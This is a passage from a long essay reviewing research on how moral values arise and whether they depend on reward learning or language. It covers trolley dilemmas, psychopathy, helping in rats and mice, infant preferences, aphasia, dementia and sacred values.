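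A 2007 study by Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) changes moral judgement. According to Cushman's (2013) summary of this and later studies, patients with vmPFC damage were more willing than other people to approve of directly harming one person to save several, but didn't differ from them when the harm was less direct.

The finding that these patients do less for others is compatible with the finding that they are more willing to approve of sacrificing someone to save a greater number. Approving of the sacrifice doesn't require special concern for the people it saves, and a person who feels little reluctance to hurt someone has less reason to reject it. *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) cites evidence that such approval sometimes goes with low empathic concern. The two findings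 also concern different things, since patients in the dilemma studies judged imaginary cases and those in Lockwood's study did real work.

### Knowing the rule without caring about it

Psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness and a lack of guilt, suggests that a person can understand a value without holding it. Steven Byrnes based this point on his acquaintance with a few people with psychopathy, but there is also experimental evidence. In 2010, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser reported that offenders with psychopathy judged moral dilemmas much as healthy people did. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

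Greene and Young (2020) describe psychopathy as a failure of value learning, which fits this conclusion. They also cite a study of brain damage that found the regions most reliably involved in antisocial behaviour were connected to the pathway between the frontal lobes and striatum, or to the amygdala and the front of the temporal lobe.

But the moral knowledge of psychopaths may not be intact either. Greene and Young note that some of them fail to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Most people think that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking out of turn would be fine with the teacher's permission. Someone who thinks both are wrong only because the authorities forbid them has missed part of what makes a rule moral. Children may learn this difference partly by getting upset when they see someone hurt. If so, a lack of feeling would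 distort a person's understanding of moral rules as well as their motivation to follow them. However, an offender might claim to take every rule equally seriously to impress the interviewer, so failing to distinguish the rules in an interview doesn't prove that he can't.

The deficit may be broader than a lack of concern for others. Oxford University reports that in the shock experiments, volunteers with more psychopathic traits accepted more shocks for themselves as well as for strangers. These were ordinary volunteers, who may differ from prisoners diagnosed with psychopathy. If the pattern holds for both groups, some people harm others partly because the prospect of harm to anyone, themselves included, does little to deter them.

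### Pushing a man off a footbridge

The psychologist Fiery Cushman has proposed a more detailed link between reward learning and morality. He argues that people assign value both to actions themselves ("Lying is wrong") and to outcomes ("If I lie to George, he will get hurt"). In his account, the first kind of evaluation corresponds to model-free learning and the second to model-based learning.

He illustrates the idea with a well-known pair of dilemmas. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the first, a bystander can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Most people approve of flipping the switch but not of pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five.

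Model-based learning treats the switch and footbridge cases alike. In both, it predicts one death from acting and five from not acting, so it favours acting by four lives. Model-free learning relies on past rewards instead, and on the playground, pushing people tends to end in tears and a scolding. Suppose pushing starts with a value of 0, every push brings a reward of −1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Under the standard rule, the value falls to −0.1 after one push, −0.19 after two and about −0.65 after ten. On the footbridge, the bystander still has that stored value of −0.65, and learning that this push would save five lives doesn't change it. Flipping a switch has no such history, so it has no negative stored value to weigh against saving the five.

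Physical contact is only part of the explanation. The man on the footbridge has to be hit for the plan to work, but the plan would work even if nobody were on the side track. Cushman suggests that model-free learning can also attach a bad value to choosing to harm someone as a step towards a goal, because that choice has usually ended badly. *Models of morality*, a 2013 paper by Crockett, describes a third case, in which a switch opens a trapdoor and drops the man onto the track. This plan also needs him to be hit, but people object to it less than to pushing him. Crockett concludes that such judgements probably come from several systems interacting, and that neither the model-free nor the model-based system corresponds neatly to a school of ethics.

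The repetition model of habit couldn't replace Cushman's account here, because most people have had equally little practice at diverting a trolley and pushing a man off a bridge.

Some of the best evidence comes from harmless acts. When people fired a fake gun at an experimenter or smacked a plastic doll against a table, their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion. Their vessels narrowed less when they watched someone else do it, although watching should have brought the same injuries to mind. In another study, people said how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, or about seeing a footballer break a leg. Discomfort with the stage knife predicted whether they would condemn sacrificing one person to save five, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart. Discomfort with the broken leg was a weak predictor or none at all.

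In a later experiment by Patricia Lockwood and colleagues, people learned to avoid electric shocks, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. Neuroscience News' *Automatic Decision-Making Prevents Us Harming Others* reports that participants relied more on model-free learning when the stranger would be hurt.

Ayars's main criticism is that aversion to an action isn't the same as thinking it wrong. Someone who once got ill from eating oysters may be repelled by them for years without thinking it wrong to eat them. Cushman's theory needs something more to turn aversion into a moral judgement, and model-free learning doesn't provide it. Ayars also found little evidence for a central prediction of the theory, that people who have been rewarded and punished differently for an action should judge it differently. For example, the theory predicts that a rugby player whose coaches have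 praised him for years for knocking people over should object less to pushing someone off the footbridge.

Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) have since found related evidence in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*. Across four experiments, 2,328 people faced 13 dilemmas in which a moral rule recommended one option and weighing costs and benefits recommended the other. They saw the outcome of each decision before facing the next dilemma, and they moved towards whichever way of deciding had produced better results. This makes it more believable that experience of consequences shapes moral judgement, but many participants were learning how much to trust rules in general, whereas Cushman's theory concerns the value of particular actions, such as pushing.

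Model-free learning also has trouble explaining why people condemn harms that look innocent. People haven't learned to associate putting a powder in someone's drink with tears and scolding. To explain why they condemn poisoning one person to save five, Cushman has to assume that model-free learning can attach value to abstract descriptions such as "poison a person". Since hardly anyone has poisoned anybody, he also has to assume that people can learn this way from what happens to others, and Ayars calls the evidence for that tentative. Allowing abstract descriptions brings the theory close to Beren Millidge's view, in which reward attaches value to concepts the person has already formed. Reward might then explain why the thought of poisoning repels us, but not how we came to classify the act as poisoning.

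### What a shared system leaves open

Byrnes and Millidge both expect moral values to act through the brain's valuation systems, so finding them there doesn't favour either view. They disagree about what gave those systems their moral content. Suppose one trader won't sell pork and another won't sell beef, each for religious reasons. Each turns down a profitable order and shows a weak striatal response to the money. Their scans might look the same, although they learned different rules.

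To study where the content of people's values comes from, researchers have to change what people learn and see whether their choices change too. In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026) placed participants among people who mostly cheated or mostly didn't. Participants cheated more when others mostly cheated, but being among mostly honest people made no difference. In the model that best explained their choices, learning that others had cheated changed how much the options were worth to them. No single brain region tracked this change across the whole group.

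A few rounds of a cheating game provide far less experience than a childhood, and participants may have soon returned to their usual standards. Still, other people's behavior affected how much participants valued being honest. This is compatible with Byrnes's view if participants were responding to the approval they expected, and with Millidge's if they had revised their idea of what one does in such a game.

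## Whether animals, infants and people without language have values

Almost everyone who takes part in experiments on moral choice can talk, including the players in the cheating game, so we can't learn from their choices whether a creature needs language to have any values. That evidence has to come from animals, babies, and adults who have lost language or never had it.

Whether animals, infants and people without language have values depends on what counts as a value. A thirsty rat prefers water to an empty dish, but this shows only that water has a high decision value for it at that moment. If a rat gives up food because another rat would get hurt, it seems to care what happens to another animal, which is closer to a moral value. Holding a norm takes more than caring, because the animal would have to treat some behaviour as what one ought to do, for example by objecting when one stranger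 takes another stranger's share. A mother can be devoted to her child without any idea that mothers ought to be, so evidence that an animal cares isn't enough to show that it holds norms.

### Rats and mice that help

In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with a cagemate shut in a narrow tube. The free rat could open the tube from outside, but nobody had taught it how. Over 12 days, 23 of 30 rats with a trapped cagemate learned to open the tube, compared with 5 of 40 rats in control conditions, such as an empty tube or one with a toy rat. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the rats opened both tubes and typically shared the chocolate.

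The rats may simply have wanted company. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tried to rule this out by making the tube open into a separate compartment, and the rats still opened it. Alan Silberberg and colleagues objected in 2014 that the rats could have kept opening the tube because they had learned to do so when it still led to contact. In their own experiment, rats learned to free a companion if they could then meet it, but not if the two were kept apart from the start.

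The free rat may instead find its companion's distress unpleasant and open the door to make itself feel better. Its own distress probably matters, because rats given an anti-anxiety drug tended to leave a cagemate trapped but still opened a tube containing chocolate. If rats wanted only relief, though, escaping should have worked just as well. Joana Carvalheiro and colleagues tested this in 2019 by adding a dark compartment, which rats like, where the free rat could escape. All but one of the rats with this compartment still learned to open the tube, although they took longer than rats without one.

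Rats also seem to learn whom to help. In a 2014 study by Ben-Ami Bartal's group, rats freed trapped strangers of their own strain but not of a strain they had never met. After living with a member of the other strain, they freed strangers of that strain too. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped that strain and not their own. This looks a little like group loyalty, and the rats learned which group to favor from experience, without language.

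A rat gives up very little by freeing a companion. Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, gave rats two levers that delivered equal amounts of food. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, pressing it also shocked a neighbouring rat. On average, the rats then used that lever less, whether or not they knew the neighbour, though individuals differed a good deal. They still did so when the harmful lever gave two pellets and the other gave one, but not when the harmful lever gave three. To put this in the same terms as the shock experiments on people, a typical rat would give up one extra pellet to spare its neighbour, but not two.

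Here too the rat might only dislike the squeal. Rats that had been shocked themselves avoided the harmful lever more, perhaps because the squeal reminded them of their own pain or warned them of danger. Switching off the anterior cingulate cortex, a region the same team had linked to catching another animal's fear, made the rats less reluctant to harm. This supports the idea that they respond to the neighbour through a feeling of their own. But people do too, and we don't usually conclude that someone who can't bear to see a friend in pain doesn't care about the friend.

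In experiments published in *Science* in 2025, Wenjian Sun, Li Zhang and colleagues put mice with companions that were unconscious from an anaesthetic. The mice sniffed and groomed them, then licked and bit at their mouths and pulled out their tongues, which opened the airway. They often removed an object that the experimenters had placed in the companion's mouth. They did more of this for mice they knew, and the companions they tended recovered sooner. The faster recovery doesn't prove that the mice were trying to help. They may have been exploring a companion that was strangely still, or trying to get a response from it. The behaviour appeared even in mice that had never met an unconscious animal before, so it is more likely to be an inborn reaction than a plan to revive the companion.

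The rodent experiments suggest that an animal doesn't need language to be moved by what happens to another. Steven Byrnes's theory of innate social drives would predict roughly this. But each experiment tests one kind of situation, and a motivational value has to hold across many. To show something more like a value, researchers would have to find that the rats that open the tube most readily also give up the lever.

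### Whether animals have norms

Researchers disagree about whether animals have norms partly because they define norms differently. Evan Westra, Kristin Andrews and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers look for patterns of conformity that a community maintains socially, without first asking whether the animals think about what they ought to do. Others, including the psychologist Michael Tomasello, think a norm applies to everyone in the group, so that a bystander has a reason to enforce it. Children of about three already enforce norms as bystanders. They protest and correct a puppet that plays a game the wrong way, even though the mistake does them no harm.

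Conformity alone is fairly easy to find in animals. Erica van de Waal and colleagues taught groups of wild vervet monkeys to eat either pink or blue maize by making the other colour taste bitter. Later, when both colours tasted fine, most males that moved to a group with the opposite preference switched to the local colour. They may have felt no pressure to conform and simply treated what the locals ate as a reasonable clue to what was safe.

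Capuchin monkeys provide the best-known case of apparent fairness. In experiments by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, monkeys that had been content to work for cucumber often refused it when they saw a partner get a grape. But they may just have been disappointed with cucumber after seeing a grape. They were also protesting about their own share, whereas a monkey with a norm of fairness should object even when it is the one that gets the grape.

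In 2012, Katrin Riedl and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees punish those who steal from others. A chimpanzee could pull a rope to take food away from another chimpanzee that had stolen it. Dominant chimpanzees did this when the food had been theirs, but chimpanzees didn't punish thieves on behalf of others, even when the victim was a relative. In a different study, chimpanzees watching films of other chimpanzees looked much longer at a chimpanzee killing an infant than at other scenes, including other kinds of aggression. But they didn't seem more agitated by it, so they may have found it surprising rather than wrong.

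Wild chimpanzees might defend norms in ways that experiments with a rope apparatus can't detect. But there is little good evidence that animals object to wrongs done to others. This modestly supports the view that norms depend on something specifically human, though that need not be language. People also differ from chimpanzees in how they cooperate, teach and raise children, and any of these could explain the difference.

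### Infants, helpers and hinderers

Babies are a better test in this respect, since they are human and can't yet talk. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes trying to climb a hill. One character, the helper, pushed the climber up from below, and another, the hinderer, pushed it back down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants also chose the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer, so they seemed both to like the helper and to dislike the hinderer.

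*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offered a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when it got to the top, and the infants may have liked the bouncing and whichever character they associated with it. Hamlin compared the two explanations in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) and concluded that the climber's gaze mattered. If the climber looked towards the top of the hill, infants could presumably tell what it was trying to do.

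Other laboratories later had trouble replicating the result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, who had detailed advice from Hamlin, showed animated versions of the scene to 32 infants, and 16 reached for the helper. The largest attempt, the ManyBabies collaboration's *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents and included 567 in the analysis. Of those who saw the climber, 49.34% preferred the helper. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed an inanimate object, and 55.85% of infants preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

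Excluding 44% of the infants is a large loss of data, but a preference as strong as the one found in 2007 should still have shown up. The collaboration concluded that the preference in the hill scene is weaker than earlier studies estimated, doesn't exist, or develops later.

Hamlin's group has since replied with a different scene. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), infants watched puppet shows at home over a video call. A bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit always rolled it back while another always ran off with it. Both rabbits then appeared on the screen for 30 seconds. The infants looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of 24 looked longer at the helper. Woo and colleagues note that pooling the published studies, including the failures, still shows an overall preference for helpers.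 They add that the ball scene has produced larger effects than some other scenes.

The pooled figure doesn't settle the matter, because it will be too high if researchers more often publish studies that find an effect. The ManyBabies laboratories, by contrast, committed to their plan in advance. The ball result comes from 24 infants, and looking differs from reaching because a baby can stare at something without liking it. But Hamlin's group also planned their study in advance, and a failure with the hill doesn't show that infants would fail with the ball.

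Even in the ball scene, the preference was fragile. When one rabbit helped four times and hindered once, or hindered four times and helped once, only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the rabbit that had helped more. The infants also didn't look reliably longer when a rabbit changed its behaviour. When the one inconsistent act came first instead of last, infants showed no sign of preferring the more helpful rabbit.

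If infants do prefer helpers, they can tell helpful behaviour from unhelpful behaviour, but they don't necessarily want to help anyone or think that the rabbit ought to give the ball back. Their preference could be a starting point for a moral value. It would be evidence against the claim that such preferences depend on speaking, but they could still depend on hearing language, since an eleven-month-old has been listening to people talk for most of a year.

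### Thought without the language network

Adults who have lost language can tell us more about whether values, once acquired, depend on language. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) argues that if any kind of thinking uses language, it should engage the language network, and people whose language network no longer works should be unable to do it. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, no kind of thinking tested so far meets either condition.

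In brain scans, the language network barely responds when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or work out what another person believes. People with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can sometimes still do sums, plan, reason about causes and understand that someone else has a false belief. Conversely, some people with genetic disorders or brain injuries speak well but reason poorly.

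This list of kinds of thinking doesn't include moral judgement. Judging an act often requires understanding what the person who did it believed. People can keep that ability after losing language, but it doesn't guarantee any concern for others.

Watumull disputes this argument in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*. He says that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself. His case is based on aesthetics and linguistic theory, and it does not explain how patients with hardly any language manage to reason.

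Logic had been one of the less certain cases, because a logical argument looks much like a series of sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned 29 adults, at least 17 of them on each task. In one task, participants had to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. Searching for the rule raised activity in the language network slightly more than applying a known rule did, but the network's response to sentences was several times larger. In another task, participants judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. The network responded to the sentences, but no more strongly when the logic was harder.

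Kean and colleagues also tested two men with profound aphasia, aged 78 and 50. Both scored near chance on grammar tests and had marked difficulty working out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". But the older man found 19 of 25 number rules and the younger found 39 of 40, much like healthy people of their age. On a standard test of completing patterns of shapes, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, roughly two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

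Larger groups of patients give a different impression. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared stroke patients with and without aphasia on tests that require no speech. In one test, 60 patients arranged pictures to tell a story. Those with aphasia scored 35% on average and the others 61%. In another, 81 patients sorted cards by a rule they had to discover, which changed without warning. Those with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of 6 rounds and the others 4.4. Patients who understood speech less well also tended to sort less well. The correlation was 0.46 after adjustment for other differences, so comprehension accounted for about a fifth of the remaining variation.

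This need not mean that reasoning uses language. A stroke can damage both language areas and the reasoning areas next to them, so the two abilities can fail together even if neither depends on the other. Baldo and colleagues allowed for the size of the damage, but two strokes of the same size can damage different areas. Kean and colleagues therefore give more weight to the rare patients who lose one ability and keep the other.

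Baldo and colleagues answer that those patients haven't lost enough language, since most have lost grammar but still understand many words and may still be able to talk to themselves silently. In the card test, none of the seven patients with the most severe comprehension problems completed more than one round, while many patients who had mainly lost grammar did well. The two men in the 2026 study had severe problems with grammar, so the objection may apply to them too. The objection is less persuasive against the scans, because the language network handles word meanings as well as grammar, and it hardly responded to the demands of logic.

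The tests are also open to dispute. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, a 2025 scanning study of native signers, argues that putting pictures in order involves internal language, because a person has to understand and construct a story. If that is right, the picture test can't measure reasoning separately from language.

Baldo and colleagues claim only that language helps with difficult reasoning, and they say explicitly that it isn't indispensable. Their claim is compatible with values surviving without language. A manager with aphasia might find it much harder to work out a fair holiday rota but still be as upset by an unfair one as before.

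### Moral judgement with little or no language

Few researchers, if any, seem to have tested moral judgement directly in people with severe aphasia. The usual tests don't work for them because they describe dilemmas in words. The closest evidence probably comes from J.W., a man whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. The right half understands only simple phrases when it is separated from the language network on the left.

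In *Moral judgement by the disconnected left and right cerebral hemispheres*, Steckler, Hamlin and colleagues (2017) showed J.W. wordless films like those used with infants. After each film, they showed him pictures of two characters and asked, "who is nicer?" He pointed with his left hand when they were testing the right half of his brain, and with his right hand when they were testing the left. In the simpler films, one character helped and the other hindered. In the rest, the characters differed only in their intentions. For example, one knocked a shelf over on purpose and the other did so by accident.

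| Chose the character who meant better | Right half | Left half |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler films | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Films that differed only in intention | 20 of 26 | 14 of 26 |

So the right half, which has little language, judged much as most adults would, while the left half, which could talk, did no better than chance. When the researchers asked J.W. to explain one of the left half's choices, he said that girls with blonde hair can't be trusted. Steckler and colleagues suspect that the left half didn't take "nicer" as a moral question, because in earlier studies it judged acts by their results when researchers asked directly whether they were acceptable.

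J.W. is only one patient, and his right hemisphere had enough language to understand the question. Picking the nicer puppet also doesn't show that he would have been nice himself. A more informative study would show these films to people like the two men with aphasia, then let them earn money for a stranger by squeezing a handle, as the patients with vmPFC damage did. If they worked as hard for the stranger as other people do, we could reject the claim that acting on a moral value requires the language network. That result wouldn't rule out Beren Millidge's view, which would be easier to test in people with dementias that damage social concepts themselves.

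Even that study couldn't show that people acquire values without language, because adults with aphasia grew up hearing that stealing is wrong and that promises matter, and lost their language decades later. Kean and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for logic, since their experiments don't address how children learn to reason.

Deaf people who grew up without access to speech or sign are more relevant to that question. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these people can learn mathematics, reason about causes and learn a great deal about the world, although lacking language harms many aspects of their thinking and delays some kinds of reasoning. Baldo's group describes one such woman, whom they call Chelsea, who was born with severe hearing loss and had no language until she got hearing aids at 32. In tests over the following years, she completed every simple visual pattern in one task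 but solved only 20% of the problems that required relating several features. She also failed to pick out what a scene looked like from the examiner's seat, possibly because she misunderstood the instructions.

Nobody appears to have tested Chelsea's values, but her family said that before she had any language, she did household chores and looked after her younger siblings. She may have done this out of affection, out of habit, or because her parents expected it, and her family could have taught her much by gesture and example. If their account is accurate, she could at least help care for others, over years and in many situations, without having a word for it.

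## How words change what people value

Chelsea seems to have helped care for her siblings before she knew any words, but most people hear about right and wrong from early childhood. Even if people can care about others without language, language may still change what they care about. Researchers have looked for this effect by giving people instructions, testing patients who are losing their concepts, offering people money to give up their principles, and teaching students moral arguments.

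Anyone who traces values to reward and action can reply that language only redirects an evaluative system it did not create. When a mother tells her son that a dog bites, he avoids the dog because he already dislikes pain. This reply is harder to make when words seem to supply what a person cares about, not just facts about how to get or avoid it.

### Being told which face brings a shock

Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016), in *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, showed 68 people pictures of two angry men. One face came with a mild electric shock about a third of the time, and the other never did. The faces swapped roles three times. The researchers told 30 participants which face to expect shocks from and announced each swap, while the other 38 had to learn this from the shocks.

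Fear makes people sweat, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. After each announcement, each face appeared at least twice before the next shock, so any immediate change in sweating had to come from the words. The main analysis covered the 20 people in each group who had sweated differently in response to the two faces before the first swap. Those who got instructions switched their response to the new face at once.

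To describe this, the researchers added a step to the standard rule for learning from errors. In effect, when an announcement comes:

new expectation for a face = (1 − ρ) × its old expectation + ρ × the other face's old expectation

ρ is 0 if the words change nothing and 1 if the two expectations swap completely. Suppose a man's expectation of a shock is 0.3 for the first face and 0 for the second. If ρ is 0.94, as estimated for the instructed group, the announcement alone lowers his expectation for the first face to about 0.02 and raises it for the second to about 0.28. The estimated ρ for the group that heard no announcements was 0.

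In people who learned only from shocks, activity in the striatum, amygdala, vmPFC and neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex followed experience. In people who got instructions, activity in the striatum and vmPFC reversed before any new shock, while activity in the amygdala kept following the shocks. A value signal in the striatum therefore doesn't prove that someone learned the value from reward or punishment.

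The amygdala result is less certain because the failure to reverse appeared in part of the right amygdala, but not when the researchers averaged over the whole region. *Instructions and experiential learning have similar impacts on pain* (Atlas, Dildine and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 40 people learned which sound came before painful heat. The striatum again followed instructions, but in people who had both instructions and experience, no region followed experience more closely than instructions. This study measured responses to the heat rather than to the warning sound, which may explain the difference.

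Words also don't change every response in the body. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* (Atlas, 2023) describes an experiment in which people took active treatments for several days. The researchers then gave everyone a placebo, but told half of them it was a new treatment with the opposite effect. Pain and movement matched what people were told, while levels of two hormones continued to match the earlier treatment. The review also describes patients with vmPFC damage on both sides who still formed expectations about pain from instructions. So vmPFC activity may change with what people are told without being necessary for instructions to work.

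The behavioural reply applies to all of these results. The participants didn't need to be told that shocks were unpleasant. The announcements changed which face they feared but didn't give them a new lasting concern.

### Concepts and the feelings that go with them

A word such as "generosity" might influence what people value more than a warning does, because it groups together acts that look quite different. In *The neural basis of human social values* (2009), people in a scanner imagined following or violating a social value in how they treated someone, and imagined that person doing the same to them. Their own acts were associated with pride when they followed the value and guilt when they violated it, while the other person's acts were associated with gratitude or indignation.

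The upper part of the anterior temporal lobe, near the temples, was more active when the social concept was more detailed, regardless of the feeling. Activity in other regions depended on the feeling. Pride and guilt were associated with activity in the vmPFC, and indignation with activity in the outer orbitofrontal cortex and the insula. Pride and gratitude also engaged regions involved in reward.

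The paper concludes that a social value combines a stable concept with a feeling that varies with context. For example, two people could agree that a large gift is generous, but one might feel proud to give it and the other embarrassed. This resembles Beren Millidge's division of a value into a concept and a learned evaluation. But the scans can't show that a person needs the concept to have the feeling.

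It is also uncertain whether social concepts have their own brain area. *Social semantics* traces that idea to a few early studies. *Mapping the Multiple Graded Contributions of the Anterior Temporal Lobe Representational Hub* repeated one of their comparisons, between social concepts and concepts about animals. Three clusters of activity passed its first whole-brain statistical threshold, and none was in the upper anterior temporal lobe. There is better evidence, much of it from patients, that the anterior temporal lobes support concepts of all kinds.

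### What two dementias take away

Two forms of frontotemporal dementia look at first like a natural experiment on whether concepts and moral feelings are separate. According to *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia*, semantic dementia mainly damages the anterior temporal lobes on both sides, and people lose concepts of every type, whether researchers test them with words or pictures. The behavioural variant mainly damages the prefrontal cortex and changes people's conduct and personality. If concepts and moral feelings were neatly separate, someone with semantic dementia might still be upset by cruelty without knowing what "cruel" means, while someone with the behavioural variant might be able to define cruelty but not mind it.

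Real cases are less clear-cut. *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection* (Rouse, Halai and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 people with semantic dementia, 26 with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia and 19 healthy people of similar age. The table gives some of their average scores.

| Test (maximum score) | Healthy | Semantic dementia | Behavioural variant |
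|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures (30) | 29.7 | 6.8 | 21.5 |
| Matching social words by meaning (36) | 33.9 | 25.1 | 26.4 |
| Matching other abstract words (36) | 35.6 | 25.5 | 28.1 |
| Knowing social norms (22) | 20.0 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Detecting sarcasm (20) | 18.7 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Completing visual patterns (12) | 10.5 | 8.3 | 5.0 |

Naming pictures and completing patterns distinguish the two diseases well, but the social tests barely do. In the norms test, people judged whether it would be acceptable to do various things in front of a stranger or acquaintance. The behavioural-variant patients did no better on it than patients with the other disease, so we can't assume that they know the norms but ignore them. Patients' knowledge of social and non-social concepts also declined together, with a correlation of 0.85, and no patient had lost only the social ones.

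There is more evidence of lost feeling in the behavioural variant. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* reports that these patients show less empathy and more readily approve of harming one person for a better overall result. In *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, patients who approved of such harm more often tended to be worse at processing emotion in faces. How often they approved was also related to grey matter volume in the vmPFC, which fits findings in patients with damage there.

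Zahn, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, describe earlier interviews with 16 behavioural-variant patients. All of them could say what their behaviour might lead to, but 12 did not feel very concerned about it. Those 12 seemed to have the knowledge without the concern, although Zahn and colleagues suspect that the interviews asked only about familiar rules. They tested 19 patients, some with features of both diseases, on less obvious consequences, such as whether ignoring an employer's requests was more likely to lead to a lower standard of living or to a violent attack. Nine scored below the normal range on long-term consequences like these.

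Six of the 19 patients did markedly worse on social concepts than on long-term consequences, and one showed the reverse pattern. Among the 15 patients with scans, those who had lost relatively more tissue at the very front of the brain tended to do worse on consequences, while those who had lost relatively more in the right anterior temporal lobe tended to do worse on concepts. So a person can lose more of one kind of social knowledge than of the other. But neither test measures how much patients care about what they know.

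Rouse, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural changes in frontotemporal dementia and their cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates*, used caregiver questionnaires to study 47 patients with either behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia or semantic dementia. Behaviour changed in the same ways in both diseases, but more severely in the behavioural variant. The severity of the changes was unrelated to the loss of social concepts or to shrinkage of the anterior temporal lobes. This counts against the team's own model, in which behaviour changes in semantic dementia mostly because social knowledge decays. It also counts against a strong version of the view that values are concepts, which predicts that the patients who lost the most social concepts would change most in their behaviour. But the questionnaires covered matters such as apathy, sleep and eating, so they might miss a patient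 who had become a little less honest.

A defender of the behavioural reply could say that concepts help people recognise an act as cruel, while other systems make cruelty upsetting. This is plausible, but the value would still depend partly on the concept. A man who can no longer recognise an insult won't feel sorry for insulting someone, however kind he is. The value may not depend on words, though, because semantic dementia also damages knowledge that people show without speaking.

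### Principles that people refuse to sell

Some people say no amount of money would make them give up a principle. *The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012) examined whether people treat such "sacred" values as rules or as goods with a very high price. The study tested 43 adults, 32 of them in a scanner.

Participants first read 124 statements, one at a time, without having to decide anything. The statements formed 62 pairs of opposites. Some pairs were trivial, such as being a Pepsi or a Coke drinker, and others were grave, such as being willing or unwilling to kill an innocent person. They then chose the statement in each pair that applied to them.

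After the scan, the researchers announced an auction. For each choice, participants could name a price between $1 and $100 for switching to the opposite statement, or refuse to sell. They rolled two ten-sided dice to get an offer. If the offer was higher than their price, they sold their answer for that amount. At the end they signed a list of their answers, including the ones they had switched.

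Because the dice set the payment, people did best by naming the lowest amount they would accept. Suppose a woman would switch an answer for $30. If she asks for $60 and rolls 45, she doesn't get to switch for $45, though she would have accepted it. If she asks for $10 and rolls 20, she has to switch for $20, which is less than the answer is worth to her.

People put an average of 59% of their answers up for sale, though individuals ranged from very few to nearly all. Berns and colleagues classed the answers people refused to sell as sacred. Participants gave 96% of these answers again when the researchers asked 6 to 14 months later. They said they had based 73% of them on right and wrong, compared with 28% of the answers they had been willing to sell.

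The researchers then examined the scans from the first reading, before participants knew about the auction. Statements about sacred values had produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the lower side of the frontal lobe. Statements about values for sale had produced more activity in parts of the parietal cortex that were also more active when people weighed costs and benefits to make a choice. The vmPFC and striatum did not respond more to the values for sale. Berns and colleagues conclude that people retrieve sacred values as rules and don't calculate their worth.

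The study provides some support for this inference about the temporoparietal junction, because the region was more active during choices that participants later attributed to right and wrong. For the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, the inference relies on other experiments in which people retrieved rules. It has the same weakness as inferring reward from activity in the striatum, since the prefrontal region also responds to words that are rich in meaning. Berns and colleagues accounted for this, and for the length and wording of the statements, and still found the difference.

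*Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* found something close to the opposite in supporters of an Al Qaeda associate. When they rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values, sacred values produced less activity than others in the inferior frontal gyrus, which overlaps with the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, and in the parietal cortex. The tasks differed, since these participants were judging how much they would sacrifice rather than just reading. Even so, activity in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex doesn't seem to be a reliable sign that a value is sacred.

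The case that people don't weigh costs and benefits is weaker still. People have little reason to work out a price when they are only reading a sentence. The auction prices were also lower than they looked, because the researchers paid each participant the average over all the items. With 62 items, a sale at $100 added only about $1.61 to the payment. Someone who refused to disown her belief in God at that price might have disowned it for a million dollars. Berns and colleagues reply that bids became rarer towards $100, so a higher limit wouldn't have made much difference. But those bids came from people who were willing to sell, so they are little evidence of what the others would have accepted.

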